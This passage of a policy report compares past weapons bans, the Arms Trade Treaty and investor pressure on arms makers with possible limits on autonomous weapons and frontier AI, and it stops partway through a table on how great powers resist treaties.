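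The ban on blinding lasers fits the strong version well. But it also needed the ICRC's evidence about untreatable injuries, since armies rarely renounce a weapon merely because they can do without it. Nobody knew how useful a blinding laser would be in battle, and governments judged that they could do without it before they had any experience of it.

### Seven attempts to limit a weapon

The table below gives utility as armies saw it at the time of each attempt, as far as the record allows.

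| Weapon and limit | Utility | Substitutes | Visibility of harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas (1899, 1925, 1992) | Uncertain in 1899; later moderate, since masks and wind reduced it | High explosives | High after 1915 | First ban collapsed in the First World War; the main powers in Europe held back in the Second; nearly all states have joined the 1992 treaty, with some violations |
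| Blinding lasers (1995) | Untested | Guns; lasers that dazzle temporarily | No victims in battle, but an injury easy to imagine | Ban has largely held; great powers accepted it |
| Landmines (1997) | Moderate | Claymores, sensors, direct fire, at some extra cost | Very high | 162 members; largest military powers outside |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | Moderate to high against spread-out targets | Partial: single warheads and target-seeking shells | High after Lebanon in 2006 | 112 members; main users outside |
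| Nuclear weapons (2017) | Very high for deterrence | None against a nuclear-armed rival | High in 1945 and at test sites; otherwise feared | No owner has joined |
| Submarines (1930, 1936) | High, especially for weaker navies | Few | High after the sinkings of the First World War | Rules protecting merchant crews collapsed in the Second |
| Aerial bombing (1899, 1907, 1923) | Low in 1899, then rising fast | Few at long range | Low at first, high by the late 1930s | First ban expired; several powers refused to renew it; draft rules of 1923 never took effect |

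The weak version of the claim fits these cases well. Nuclear weapons and submarines, which were the most useful and had the fewest substitutes, were hard to limit even though the harm they did was notorious. The leading naval powers, including Germany, had accepted rules for submarines. But the rules required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, which meant giving up the surprise that made submarines useful.

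The strong version is harder to judge. Nothing in the table plainly refutes it, but almost any banned weapon can pass its test if a partial substitute is enough. The Nautilus Institute's *The Landmine Ban and NGOs* describes the mine treaty as a majority of states banning "a weapon retaining military utility". A defender of the strong version would reply that Claymores were a partial substitute.

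The availability of substitutes also doesn't explain well which states joined the mine ban. The United States had better substitutes than almost any other country and did not join, while Mozambique and Angola, with far fewer, did. The harm mines did in a country and the threats on its borders seem to have mattered at least as much as its equipment. The recent return of demand for mines in Europe also suggests this.

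Poison gas is also not a clear case of a weapon that armies could do without. Fear of retaliation helps explain the restraint in its use during the Second World War, and an army can fear retaliation without thinking gas useless. Price (1995), in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, asks why gas, alone among countless innovations in weaponry, became so stigmatized, and looks for the answer in how people interpreted the weapon over time.

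Aerial bombing is the most worrying precedent for anyone who wants to act early. In 1899, governments accepted a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, partly because balloons were too inaccurate to be of much use. An American delegate argued for the time limit by saying that better aircraft might one day make bombing decisive. By 1907 aircraft had improved, and France, Germany, Russia and other governments declined to renew the ban.

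### Judging a weapon after it is gone

Much of the evidence that mines are useless dates from after the treaty and is partly a result of it. Tollefsen and Evans, who both work for the ICRC, point out that mine design has hardly advanced since the 1980s and that mines are expensive because few production lines remain. But according to EU Nonproliferation eLearning, only 12 of more than 50 past producers remained in 2023, and a weapon that most of its makers have abandoned will become outdated however useful it was originally.

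In 2004 ten officers reviewed the 1996 study for the ICRC and said antipersonnel mines were as obsolete as the sword and the pike. They noted that none of the treaty's 144 members was known to have made alternatives to mines a priority, and inferred that nobody needed them. But most of those members faced no threat of invasion at the time, which would explain the low priority equally well.

Evidence from the war in Ukraine avoids some of this problem, because both armies had mines. Tollefsen and Evans cite Russian and Norwegian analyses of the war's first thousand days, which offer no significant evidence that antipersonnel mines brought a measurable advantage. However, reports from the war rarely separate antipersonnel mines from anti-vehicle mines. The two are often used together, because regular forces use antipersonnel mines mostly to stop enemy deminers from removing anti-vehicle mines,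 according to The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?*. This makes the separate contribution of antipersonnel mines hard to measure, and the European governments that have left the treaty do not think it is negligible.

Campaigners also bias the record by choosing weapons they think they can get banned. Modern bans therefore cover more dispensable weapons than a random sample would, which makes low utility look more decisive than it is. The fairest check is what armies believed before a ban. In 1994 the government experts still called mines irreplaceable, but within four years most of their governments had signed the ban or were preparing to. This favours the view that a weapon's dispensability is constructed, though opinion moved furthest where armies actually lost little by giving the weapon up. Two decades of similar argument have not changed the position of nuclear-armed states.

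### What armies and civilians would lose by limiting AI

Among the proposed AI limits, rules on autonomous weapons face the most visible military demand. Tollefsen and Evans cite an estimate that drones now cause 80% of troop casualties. People still steer most drones, but an enemy can jam the radio link, which gives armies a reason to let the machine finish an attack alone. The mine debate is an awkward precedent because sensors and drones are a large part of the case that armies can do without mines. In the system praised in the 1996 study, a soldier confirmed every shot, whereas an autonomous weapon removes that soldier. Keeping a person in control is the obvious substitute, but it is slower and usually needs a working link.

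Armies could give up much less under a narrow ban. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) reports seven principles that followed a conference of experts and AI companies in California, one of which would keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under meaningful human control. Leaders have little to gain from handing over that decision, although a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might want an automatic reply. The ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people would still allow autonomous defences against missiles, which humans are often too slow to stop. Like the laser protocol, the proposal is narrow, but armies will have more to give up if they come to depend on drones that hunt infantry. *From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026) notes that opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons can also dismiss the threat as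 futuristic because the harm is still anticipated.

Bans on particular civilian uses usually have little effect on armies because governments exempt military use, as the European Union did in its AI law.

Limits on frontier AI would also restrict civilian uses, a problem that mine campaigners never faced. Landmines have no significant civilian use, and banning them gives farmers their fields back, so governments had to weigh only what their armies would lose. A general-purpose AI model may write software, help a doctor and plan a military operation, so even a government whose generals had no interest in it could decide that a ban would sacrifice too many civilian benefits. Shaw and colleagues draw on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find restraint harder when military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and a technology is widely integrated into both the armed forces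 and the economy.

The chemical weapons treaty handled a similar problem by regulating chemicals according to their purpose. It lets industry make chlorine for water treatment but forbids its use as a weapon. This approach would work for many military uses of AI, but not for superintelligence, where the danger people fear comes from the system's abilities, whatever its makers intend. A ban on superintelligence alone would at least leave today's models in use. It would still mean giving up the benefits people expect from superintelligence, which does not yet exist, including cures and economic growth. Governments that expect large benefits would consider that a very great loss.

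Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can borrow an argument from the mine debate, where evidence that mines killed the soldiers who laid them weakened the military's own case for using them. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it has no military use for the state that builds it, and that state's army would lose nothing under a ban. But the claim that nobody can control it is a prediction that governments would have to accept, and a government that expects to keep control will see superintelligence as the most useful weapon ever made.

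## The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates instead of prohibiting

No army will give up rifles, tanks and aircraft, and armies can use all of them lawfully. Campaigners therefore tried to reduce the harm from these weapons by asking for limits on who could buy them. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires exporting governments to refuse sales in a few circumstances and to assess the risk of harm before approving any others. César Jaramillo, a disarmament researcher in Canada, calls it an arms control treaty rather than a disarmament treaty because it accepts the legal arms trade as legitimate.

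### Ten years from campaign to treaty

The idea began with a code of conduct that Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica, and other Nobel peace laureates published in 1997. It would have barred arms sales to any buyer that failed even one of its criteria, which included promoting democracy. Governments found that too ambitious, according to the Small Arms Survey's *Breaking New Ground?* (2014), so in 2001 NGOs circulated a new draft based on obligations states already had. In October 2003 Amnesty International, Oxfam and the International Action Network on Small Arms launched the Control Arms campaign to win support for a global treaty.

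Costa Rica and the United Kingdom were the first governments to push for the Arms Trade Treaty. British arms companies already faced humanitarian export rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. Erickson notes that some of the leading governments put industry representatives on their delegations. In December 2006 the UN General Assembly voted 153 to 1 to study a treaty, with the United States opposed and 24 countries abstaining.

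Unlike the landmine coalition, the supporters did not want a treaty without at least one of the two largest exporters, the United States and Russia, because they thought it would lack legitimacy and effect. They waited until the United States agreed in late 2009 to negotiate. According to Erickson, they then kept the talks under a consensus rule at American insistence, made the wording more flexible and left out any provision on arming non-state groups.

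The first negotiating conference, in July 2012, ran for four weeks and failed. Governments disagreed about ammunition, human rights criteria and non-state groups, according to Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Arms Trade Treaty*, and the United States asked for more time. A second conference finished a text in March 2013, but Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked its adoption. Syria complained that the treaty did not forbid arming rebels, a ban the United States had wanted left out.

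Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April 2013 by 154 votes to 3. China, Russia and India were among the 23 states that abstained. The vote saved the treaty, but the text still contained the concessions governments had made in their failed attempt to reach consensus.

### One export decision, step by step

In September 2024, during the war in Gaza, the British government suspended about 30 licences for military exports to Israel. It had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the laws of war, so there was a clear risk that Israel might use the equipment in serious violations, according to 11KBW's *Zac Sammour and Aliya Al-Yassin act in challenge to UK Government export* (2025), a note from a barristers' chambers. But it exempted parts for the F-35 fighter that go into a shared international supply chain, which also supplies Israel.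 "Clear risk" is the test in Britain's own licensing criteria. The treaty, whose text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2015), requires governments to answer a slightly different series of questions.

The exporter must first establish whether the treaty covers the goods. The treaty covers eight categories of weapon, including combat aircraft. It covers parts only if the export "is in a form that provides the capability to assemble" one of these weapons, so a government might argue that a single spare part falls outside the treaty.

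If the goods are covered, Article 6 forbids the export in three cases:

- it would break a UN Security Council measure such as an arms embargo;
- it would break another international agreement that binds the exporter;
- the exporter knows, when it approves the export, that the goods would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes.

The Security Council had no embargo on Israel. The third case depends on what "knows" means. One possible standard, from the statute of the International Criminal Court, is awareness that something will happen in the ordinary course of events. The United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* records declarations by Switzerland and Liechtenstein that a government knows something if it has reliable information giving it substantial grounds to believe it. A shared stock of parts makes knowledge hard to prove under either standard, because an exporter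 can say that it does not know which aircraft will receive a given part.

If Article 6 does not forbid the export, Article 7 requires the government to assess whether the goods would undermine peace and security, or could be used to commit or facilitate terrorism, organised crime, or a serious violation of human rights or the laws of war. It must also take account of the risk of serious violence against women and children. "Could be used" is an easy test to meet. The judges who later heard the case on the F-35 parts accepted that these could be used to break the laws of war, according to the International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*.

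The government must then consider whether it can reduce the risk. Keeping the parts out of Israeli aircraft would have been the obvious way, but according to GDN Online's *Court rejects NGO’s challenge over F-35 parts to Israel*, the court found that the minister faced a "blunt choice" between accepting the exemption and leaving the F-35 programme. The government argued that leaving would do profound and immediate damage to national security.

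Finally, the government must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains. Most states that spoke about this wording during the negotiations wanted "substantial" instead, but the United States strongly supported "overriding". The treaty does not define the term, and governments interpret it in at least three ways.

| Who holds this reading | When the exporter must refuse | What it would mean for the F-35 parts |
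|---|---|---|
| Switzerland and Liechtenstein | One of the listed harms is more likely than not, even after steps to reduce the risk | The answer depends on how probable a violation is |
| New Zealand | The risk of a listed harm is substantial | A substantial risk is enough, however useful the exports are to allies |
| United States, during the negotiations | The risk outweighs what the export adds to peace and security | The needs of NATO could justify the export |

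### When a government decides wrongly

The exporting government alone decides whether to approve an export. In Britain, the business secretary makes that decision. The treaty encourages a government to reconsider an approved export if it learns something new, but does not require it to. Each member enforces only its own national laws. The treaty has no inspectors or penalties, so anyone who thinks a government has decided wrongly must usually go to that country's courts.

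Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged Britain's F-35 exports in court. The High Court recorded that Al-Haq argued, among other grounds, that the minister had misapplied Articles 6 and 7 of the treaty. In June 2025 the court rejected the claim and left the question to ministers, who answer to parliament. *Court of Appeal refuses Al-Haq permission to appeal*, a statement by the Campaign Against Arms Trade, explains that Britain had never made the treaty part of its domestic law. The Court of Appeal's *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025) records that the judges refused permission to appeal on 12 November 2025. According to *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports*, by GLAN, a legal group that supported Al-Haq, both courts found that judges could not decide whether the F-35 exemption complied with the laws of war, and neither found that it did.

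The lawsuit may still have had some effect. Al-Haq says it contributed to the 2024 suspension, which came nine months after the claim began. Eichner (2026) reports in *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel as policy tightens* that Britain has since refused more than 50 further licence applications. But the F-35 parts remain largely exempt.

Courts have occasionally gone further when national law gave them a test to apply. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that Britain had acted unlawfully in licensing arms for Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen without assessing whether earlier Saudi air strikes had broken the laws of war. Ministers stopped granting new licences, did the assessment, called any violations isolated incidents and resumed in July 2020. The High Court rejected a second challenge in 2023. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court, relying on European Union rules and the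 treaty, ordered the government to stop sending F-35 parts to Israel. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the appeal court should have left the decision to the minister, but told the minister to reassess the risk.

In these cases judges were willing to require a proper assessment, but much less willing to replace the government's answer with their own. CAAT's *Dead Letter* (2026) argues that British officials rigged their assessments of both Saudi Arabia and Israel to reach predetermined conclusions. CAAT is a campaign group, but the treaty provides no neutral body that could test its claim.

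Germany's arms exports to Israel show how differently the treaty can be read. Germany approved about €1.47 billion of these exports between October 2023 and June 2026, according to *Arming International Crimes* (2026), a report by the Berlin legal organisation ECCHR. ECCHR thinks the exports passed the treaty's "overriding risk" threshold long ago. The German government briefly restricted new licences in August 2025 but never stopped exports altogether.

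### Who joined and who reports

The treaty's 118 members include France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and South Korea, all large exporters, and China, which acceded in July 2020. Russia and India never signed, while Israel and Türkiye signed but did not ratify. Even Kenya, one of the seven governments that sponsored the first UN resolution, took part only as an observer in the members' August 2026 meeting, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026).

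The United States signed the treaty in September 2013 under President Barack Obama, but a majority of senators opposed it. In April 2019 President Donald Trump announced that he was withdrawing the signature. The Heritage Foundation (2023), a conservative think tank, quotes him as saying that the treaty failed to deal with irresponsible arms sales and gave a platform to people who wanted to restrict American sales to allies. That July the government told the UN that it did not intend to join and had no legal obligations from signing.

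Eight of the 25 largest arms exporters in 2020 were outside the treaty, and they accounted for 62% of recorded exports, according to Impakter's *UN Arms Trade Treaty’s difficult first decade*.

Members must report their arms exports and imports every year, though they may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation by an official of the treaty's secretariat, shows that members submitted 87% of the reports due for 2015 but only 61% of those due for 2025. This comparison exaggerates the decline, because late reports for 2025 will still arrive. At the same stage, members had submitted 72% of the reports for 2015, and the rate for later years has mostly been between 54% and 64%. The growth of secrecy is clearer, since members kept 8% of their reports for 2015 private, compared with 30% of those for 2025.

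Many published reports also lack detail. Only 23% of members submitted a report for 2024 that was detailed enough to be meaningfully transparent, according to Control Arms' *Transparency and Reporting* (2026). Outsiders therefore often cannot see which weapons a member exported, let alone how it judged the risk.

### Whether exports changed

Research on the treaty has dealt mainly with national laws and reports, and much less with the weapons that countries ship. *The Arms Trade Treaty at 10*, a review by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, criticises this neglect. In another assessment, the center credits the treaty with prompting many countries to adopt or improve export rules. It adds that the treaty set no numerical measures of success and that ten years may be too short to judge.

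The treaty's effect is also hard to measure because European exporters had similar rules before 2013. The Small Arms Survey reports that some exporters wanted the treaty to require no more than they already did. When Britain refuses an arms export today, it may therefore have done so without the treaty. China should be a better test because it joined later and was not bound by the European rules. Bromund and Mosley (2023), in *How Progressives Enable China’s Exploitation of the Arms Trade Treaty*, argue that China joined to win applause and did not change its behaviour. Their employer, the Heritage Foundation, opposes the treaty, and they wrote less than three years after China joined.

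A more sympathetic critic, a University of Manchester researcher, reaches a similar conclusion about exporters in general. In an article republished by the Indian news site Udayavani, the researcher argues that governments still sell arms wherever there is demand unless a sale would do them huge political damage.

Arms embargoes have been easier to study. Baronchelli, Caruso and Ricciuti (2022), in *Trade in Small Arms and Light Weapons*, examined exports between 9,275 pairs of countries from 1990 to 2017 and estimated that an embargo cuts small-arms exports to its target by 33%. An embargo names a country and leaves the exporter little discretion. The study did not test the Arms Trade Treaty, and governments usually impose embargoes after opinion has turned against the target, so the comparison is rough. But the finding suggests that a clear prohibition can change exports even though many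 sellers evade it.

### What the concessions bought

The landmine coalition refused American demands at Oslo in 1997, and the United States did not sign the treaty. The arms trade coalition accepted many American demands, and the United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty but renounced its signature six years later. The weaker duties meant to secure that signature remain in the treaty. Governments also accepted lighter rules for ammunition because Russia, the United States and others objected to including it. Members must assess the risk of exporting ammunition but need not report those exports. Russia has not joined the treaty either.

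One argument for the treaty is that China has joined it but not the bans, and its membership gives other governments a legal basis for questioning Chinese arms sales. The treaty's weak obligations probably made it easier for China to join. During the talks, China resisted any explicit mention of gifts and loans of arms, so governments still disagree about whether the treaty covers them.

More seriously, the Arms Trade Treaty gives campaigners no clear rule to defend. A photograph of a soldier laying an antipersonnel mine can be enough to show that a member has broken the Mine Ban Treaty. To show that a member has broken the Arms Trade Treaty, campaigners must usually establish what officials knew, how they weighed it and what counts as an "overriding" risk. Governments can answer that they did the assessment, which makes a disputed sale look responsible.

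Regulation still has one strong argument in its favour, which is that tanks and rifles kill far more people than most banned weapons and no coalition could have banned them. For technologies like these, the realistic alternative to a weak treaty was no treaty. The coalition's mistake was perhaps less in choosing to regulate than in letting the text depend so heavily on one government that could later abandon it.

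### AI rules built the same way

Most existing AI rules resemble the Arms Trade Treaty more than the weapons bans. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Under the accompanying code of practice, developers should proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention also relies on risk assessment. American officials review licence applications to export advanced chips to China, and a US rule of January 2025, withdrawn that May, would have required licences to export the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models.

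"Acceptable" leaves as much room for interpretation as "overriding". A company assessing its own model also has the same conflict of interest as a government assessing its own arms sale, although European regulators can check the company's work and fine it. An international version would need a similar outside check and a threshold that governments define before anyone has a particular sale or release to defend.

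The timing of the decision matters more for AI models than for weapons. Britain can still block the next shipment of F-35 parts, but a developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot recall the copies. A duty to reassess later would therefore be almost no use for such releases.

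## Financial pressure on the makers of banned weapons

A weapons ban does not bind companies in countries that stay outside it, but many of those companies borrow from banks and sell shares to pension funds in countries that have joined. Campaigners have tried to use this dependence to make producing banned weapons bad for business even where it is legal. In their best-known success, the American company Textron stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, although the United States had not joined the ban.

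### How a treaty clause reaches a bank

The landmine and cluster munition treaties forbid members to assist anyone in producing the weapons, but neither mentions money. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2011) argues that investing in production is a form of assistance, and it wants members to pass laws preventing such investment. Norway had accepted similar reasoning for landmines in 2002, when its legal advisers concluded that even a small stake in Singapore Technologies Engineering, which made antipersonnel mines, could violate the Mine Ban Treaty. The state oil fund sold its shares.

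The argument is strongest for a government's own money, because the treaty binds the government directly. A private bank has no treaty obligations until a national law creates them. The Law Library of Congress' *Laws Prohibiting Investments in Controversial Weapons* compares countries that have passed such laws. Many other members of the cluster munition ban have issued only ministerial statements or similar measures, which leave their banks and funds free to decide whether to invest.

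A fund that excludes a company sells its shares and bonds and buys no more. The company loses no money immediately, because other investors buy the shares. If investors who own a tenth of the market all sold, the rest would need to hold about 11% more of the company and would probably want a slightly lower price, so the company would raise a little less when it next issued shares. A ban on lending puts more pressure on the company because it cuts off new money, although a bank in another country can lend instead. A fund that excludes a company also gives up shareholder engagement, in which investors keep their shares and use votes and meetings to press managers for change.

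Exclusion may therefore do more through publicity than through prices. When a large public fund names a company as unfit to own, politicians and customers notice, and this is one way a treaty's stigma can reach a company in a country that has not joined.

### Belgium's law and Norway's list

In 2006 Belgium became the first country to ban cluster munitions. In 2007 its parliament unanimously extended an existing law against financing landmine producers to cover cluster munition makers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Ban Investment in Cluster Munitions* (2009). The law's definition of financing, quoted in Stop Explosive Investments' *States Banning Investments* (2014), includes credits, bank guarantees and securities that a bank buys for its own account. Shares bought for clients are harder to restrict. A similar Belgian law of 2009, on depleted uranium weapons, exempts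 index funds, which copy a stock market index, according to BankTrack's *No Belgian money for depleted uranium weapons*.

The Belgian law came a year before governments adopted the cluster munition treaty, so it cannot have depended on the treaty's assistance clause. JURIST (2007) reported that two large Belgian banks, KBC and Fortis, had dropped the producers even earlier. The pressure on Belgian banks therefore began with a national campaign, and the treaty later gave campaigners elsewhere a legal argument for doing the same.

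Norway's oil fund, formally the Government Pension Fund Global, adopted ethical guidelines in 2004. The following year it excluded several makers of cluster munitions, including Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics and Raytheon, and at the end of 2008 it also excluded Textron. Investors abroad used its exclusions as a reference, according to a report for LO, Norway's main trade union federation.

PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, published nine reports between 2009 and 2018 naming the investors in cluster munition producers. The 2011 edition listed 166 financial institutions. PAX's *Worldwide investments in Cluster Munitions* (2017) also listed 166, which had invested $31 billion in six producers over four years. Investment had risen since the previous edition, even though 88 institutions now had policies against it. The final edition, which Altiorem's *Worldwide investments in cluster munitions*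 summarises, found that investment was falling and that two manufacturers had recently ended production.

### Why Textron stopped

Textron made the CBU-105, a cluster bomb that the ban covers. The United States last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007, and after that American companies built them only for foreign orders, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*. Saudi Arabia was one of the buyers, and Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International found that the Saudi-led coalition had used Textron's bombs in Yemen.

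In late May 2016 the US government suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia. On 16 June the House of Representatives voted 216 to 204 against writing the suspension into law, according to Human Rights Watch (2016). Textron announced on 30 August that it would stop producing cluster munitions.

Textron said in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, quoted by Inside Defense, that orders had fallen and that sales relied on foreign customers, which required approval from both the executive branch and Congress. The "current political environment" had made that approval difficult to obtain, it said. Defense Daily reported that Textron expected restructuring charges of $110 million to $140 million, in large part because of the decision. These charges were minor for a company with revenue of about $13.8 billion that year, most of it from aircraft and helicopters.

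Campaigners believe that investors also influenced Textron's decision to stop producing cluster munitions. PAX had counted 49 financial institutions with money in Textron between 2012 and 2016 and had urged investors to withdraw it. In Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions*, Megan Burke, director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, links the decision to years of this work.

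In the passages of the filing quoted in news reports, Textron blames orders and approvals, not lenders or shareholders. A company has little reason to admit that campaigners influenced it, but it has legal reasons to be accurate with its investors, and Textron's explanation fits that summer's events. By PAX's own count, investment in the producers was rising at about the time Textron left, so a shortage of capital is an unlikely cause. Textron probably left because it lost orders. The treaty may have contributed to that loss, because it helped make sales of a legal American weapon controversial in Congress, although the evidence from Yemen would have troubled many members anyway.

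Textron kept delivering cluster bombs throughout 2017, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*. Singapore Technologies Engineering announced its exit from cluster munitions in November 2015, thirteen years after the Norwegian fund sold its shares in the company over landmines.

Damage to a company's name better explains a smaller case. In January 2021 the American arms company Northrop Grumman said it would leave a US government contract to test the shelf life of stored cluster munitions. It had inherited the contract by buying another firm, so a lack of orders does not explain the decision. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Contractor Distances Itself from Cluster Munitions* (2021) treats the decision as a sign that the stigma was spreading. But the company gave up very little, and it remains one of the largest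 contractors for nuclear weapons.

### The nuclear weapon makers' financiers

PAX and the nuclear ban campaign ICAN run a similar project called *Don't Bank on the Bomb*. Its latest report, *Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder, 2026), found 301 financial institutions with significant ties to 25 nuclear weapon producers between January 2023 and September 2025, up from 260 in the previous analysis. The institutions held $709 billion in shares and bonds and had provided about $300 billion in loans and underwriting (helping a company sell new shares or bonds).

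| Type of finance, in billions of dollars | 2022 analysis | 2023 analysis | 2024 analysis | 2025 analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held | 454 | 471 | 508 | 697 |
| Bonds held | 7 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Loans | 180 | 222 | 205 | 208 |
| Underwriting | 105 | 55 | 65 | 92 |

These sums are the companies' total financing, so Boeing's includes money for airliners. Muñoz and Snyder acknowledge this but argue that money for one part of a company frees funds for the others. The jump in shareholdings overstates investors' growing interest, because a rising share price makes an existing holding worth more even if the investor buys no more. Loans, which bring the companies new money, grew by only about 1% in the last year.

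The number of financiers had been falling before the latest report. In *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry* (Muñoz), ICAN presented a drop of a quarter since the nuclear ban took effect in 2021 as an important trend. But the value of the shares and bonds held rose by more than $50 billion between the 2022 and 2024 analyses. The ten largest investors now account for 67% of the total, and eight of them are American. Vanguard holds $108 billion and BlackRock $95 billion, much of it in index funds, which do not choose companies individually.

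Countries that have joined the nuclear ban treaty have little of this money to withhold. Only three of the 301 institutions come from these countries, and all three are South African.

### Rearmament and looser rules

European governments had once asked funds to avoid some arms companies, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led them to seek more private money for defence. In 2025 the European Commission projected that defence investment could reach about €800 billion over four years, and it began removing rules that discouraged investors.

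One of these rules required the EU's climate benchmarks, stock indexes for investors who want to support the Paris climate agreement, to exclude companies involved in "controversial weapons". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1818* (2025) replaced this term with "prohibited weapons", defined as antipersonnel mines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons. Comments from three member states included suggestions for a wider definition. The Commission refused, saying that the treaties on other weapons either banned only their use or, in the case of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, let the nuclear powers keep their weapons.

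Soler and Genovese (2025) reported that the European Parliament let the change pass in November 2025 despite objections from the left. Existing benchmarks had to follow it from 30 June 2026. The Commission also published a notice that explicitly excludes nuclear weapons from the EU's definition. Muñoz and Snyder note that the notice does not mention autonomous weapons, which implies that the EU's sustainable investment rules do not treat them as unacceptable.

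The regulation's definition of banned weapons covers those expressly prohibited by conventions to which most EU members belong. Mines and cluster munitions stay on the list even during a rearmament drive because enough European governments still belong to the treaties banning them. Only Austria, Ireland and Malta among the 27 have joined the nuclear ban, so nuclear weapons fall outside the definition.

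Private investors also loosened their policies. Muñoz and Snyder report that the German insurer Allianz opened its sustainable funds to nuclear weapon makers in March 2025, that the Swedish bank SEB now accepts those based in NATO countries, and that the Danish pension fund PFA gave up a comprehensive exclusion. KBC, which had dropped cluster munition makers before Belgian law required it, has reportedly eased its restrictions on nuclear weapons.

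Norway's reversal is the most striking because other investors had followed its exclusion list. In November 2025, Norway's parliament ordered the fund to put off ethics-based investment decisions while a committee reviewed the rules, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norway Pension Giant's 'Ethical' Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament*. The fund's Council on Ethics may still pass information to Norges Bank, the central bank that runs the fund, but may not recommend exclusions, according to the council's annual report, *Årsmelding 2025*.

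In its report of 15 October 2026, the committee proposed letting the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for the United States, Britain and France, according to Tveitdal (*Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, 2026). Reuters had earlier put the combined market value of the 14 defence companies that could become eligible at about $1 trillion (*Norway wealth fund may invest in top defence firms after 21-year ban*).

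Jens Stoltenberg, Norway's finance minister and a former head of NATO, called it a paradox that a NATO member's fund could not invest in the companies behind the alliance's nuclear deterrent. Several parties on which the minority government relies oppose the change, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). Parliament is due to vote in 2027. A government can evidently suspend such a rule within weeks, whereas leaving the Mine Ban Treaty takes at least six months.

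### What investors could refuse an AI company

Textron could stop making one type of bomb and keep selling helicopters. Frontier AI developers have no comparable choice, because advanced AI is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic and central to the plans of the largest technology companies. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, including data centres, energy and leases of up to 30 years. An investor who asked these five companies to stop developing more capable systems would be asking them to write off much of that spending.

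Shareholders also lack the votes to force a change. According to Fortune's October 2026 report on Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, a trust elects most of the company's board, and a single share held through the founders' own company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders of Meta and Alphabet also control most of the votes in their companies. Engagement with these companies therefore depends on persuading a few people who have already decided to build advanced AI.

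Exclusion would be expensive for investors. Schjerva (2026), in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, warns that Norway's proposed rules could make companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia "too big to exclude". The committee wants Norges Bank to consider whether the fund would remain broad and diversified without a company, and how the company's home country might retaliate. Retaliation is a real concern, since American politicians reacted angrily in 2025 when the fund excluded the machinery maker Caterpillar. The committee also proposes that selling generic products should not normally lead to exclusion when a customer misuses them. A general-purpose AI model could easily count as such a product. Schjerva works for a public affairs firm, the article is an opinion piece, and parliament has not adopted the rules. However, large funds everywhere face the same difficulty in excluding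 the biggest companies in the index.

For now, campaigners also couldn't make the legal argument that a bank's loan assists a banned activity, because no treaty prohibits developing any kind of AI.

Lenders may still be the most promising source of pressure. According to The Next Web, Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than they took in by October 2026, which makes companies more dependent on outside money. A lender financing a data centre can attach conditions to the loan, such as outside safety tests of the models trained there. A bank that did this alone would probably lose the business to a competitor, so regulators in several financial centres would need to support the conditions.

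If insurers can't estimate what an AI system might cost them in claims, they can refuse cover or demand better evidence of safety without a treaty or a moral judgement. This would affect smaller developers and corporate customers most, since the largest companies can bear many losses themselves.

Public pension funds have their best opportunity to put financial pressure on an AI company when it first sells shares to the public. The money from that sale goes to the company, whereas a fund that sells its shares later only passes them to another investor. But a boycott of a popular offering would achieve little unless many large funds joined it.

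Financial pressure fits autonomous weapons better because a diversified arms company could drop one weapon, or the feature that lets it attack without human action, and keep the rest of its business. Under the EU's narrower wording, campaigners could aim to get 14 of the 27 member states to join a treaty that expressly bans certain autonomous weapons. That would create a strong case for adding those weapons to the prohibited list, though the Commission would still have to amend the definition.

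## How great powers resist treaties made without them

A great power cannot veto a treaty that other states negotiate outside a consensus forum, but it can delay the treaty, weaken it or limit its membership. The table lists seven methods that holdouts have used since the 1990s. They have also joined the talks to demand exceptions, as the United States did at Oslo in 1997. Most of the documented cases are American, probably because leaks have exposed far more American diplomacy than Russian or Chinese diplomacy.

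| Method | Main case | Cost to the user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the subject in a consensus forum | Cluster munitions in the CCW, to 2006 | Blame for deadlock | Delay, until supporters left |
| Offer a weaker rival text | CCW draft protocol on cluster munitions, 2011 | Some limits on its own weapons | Rejected |
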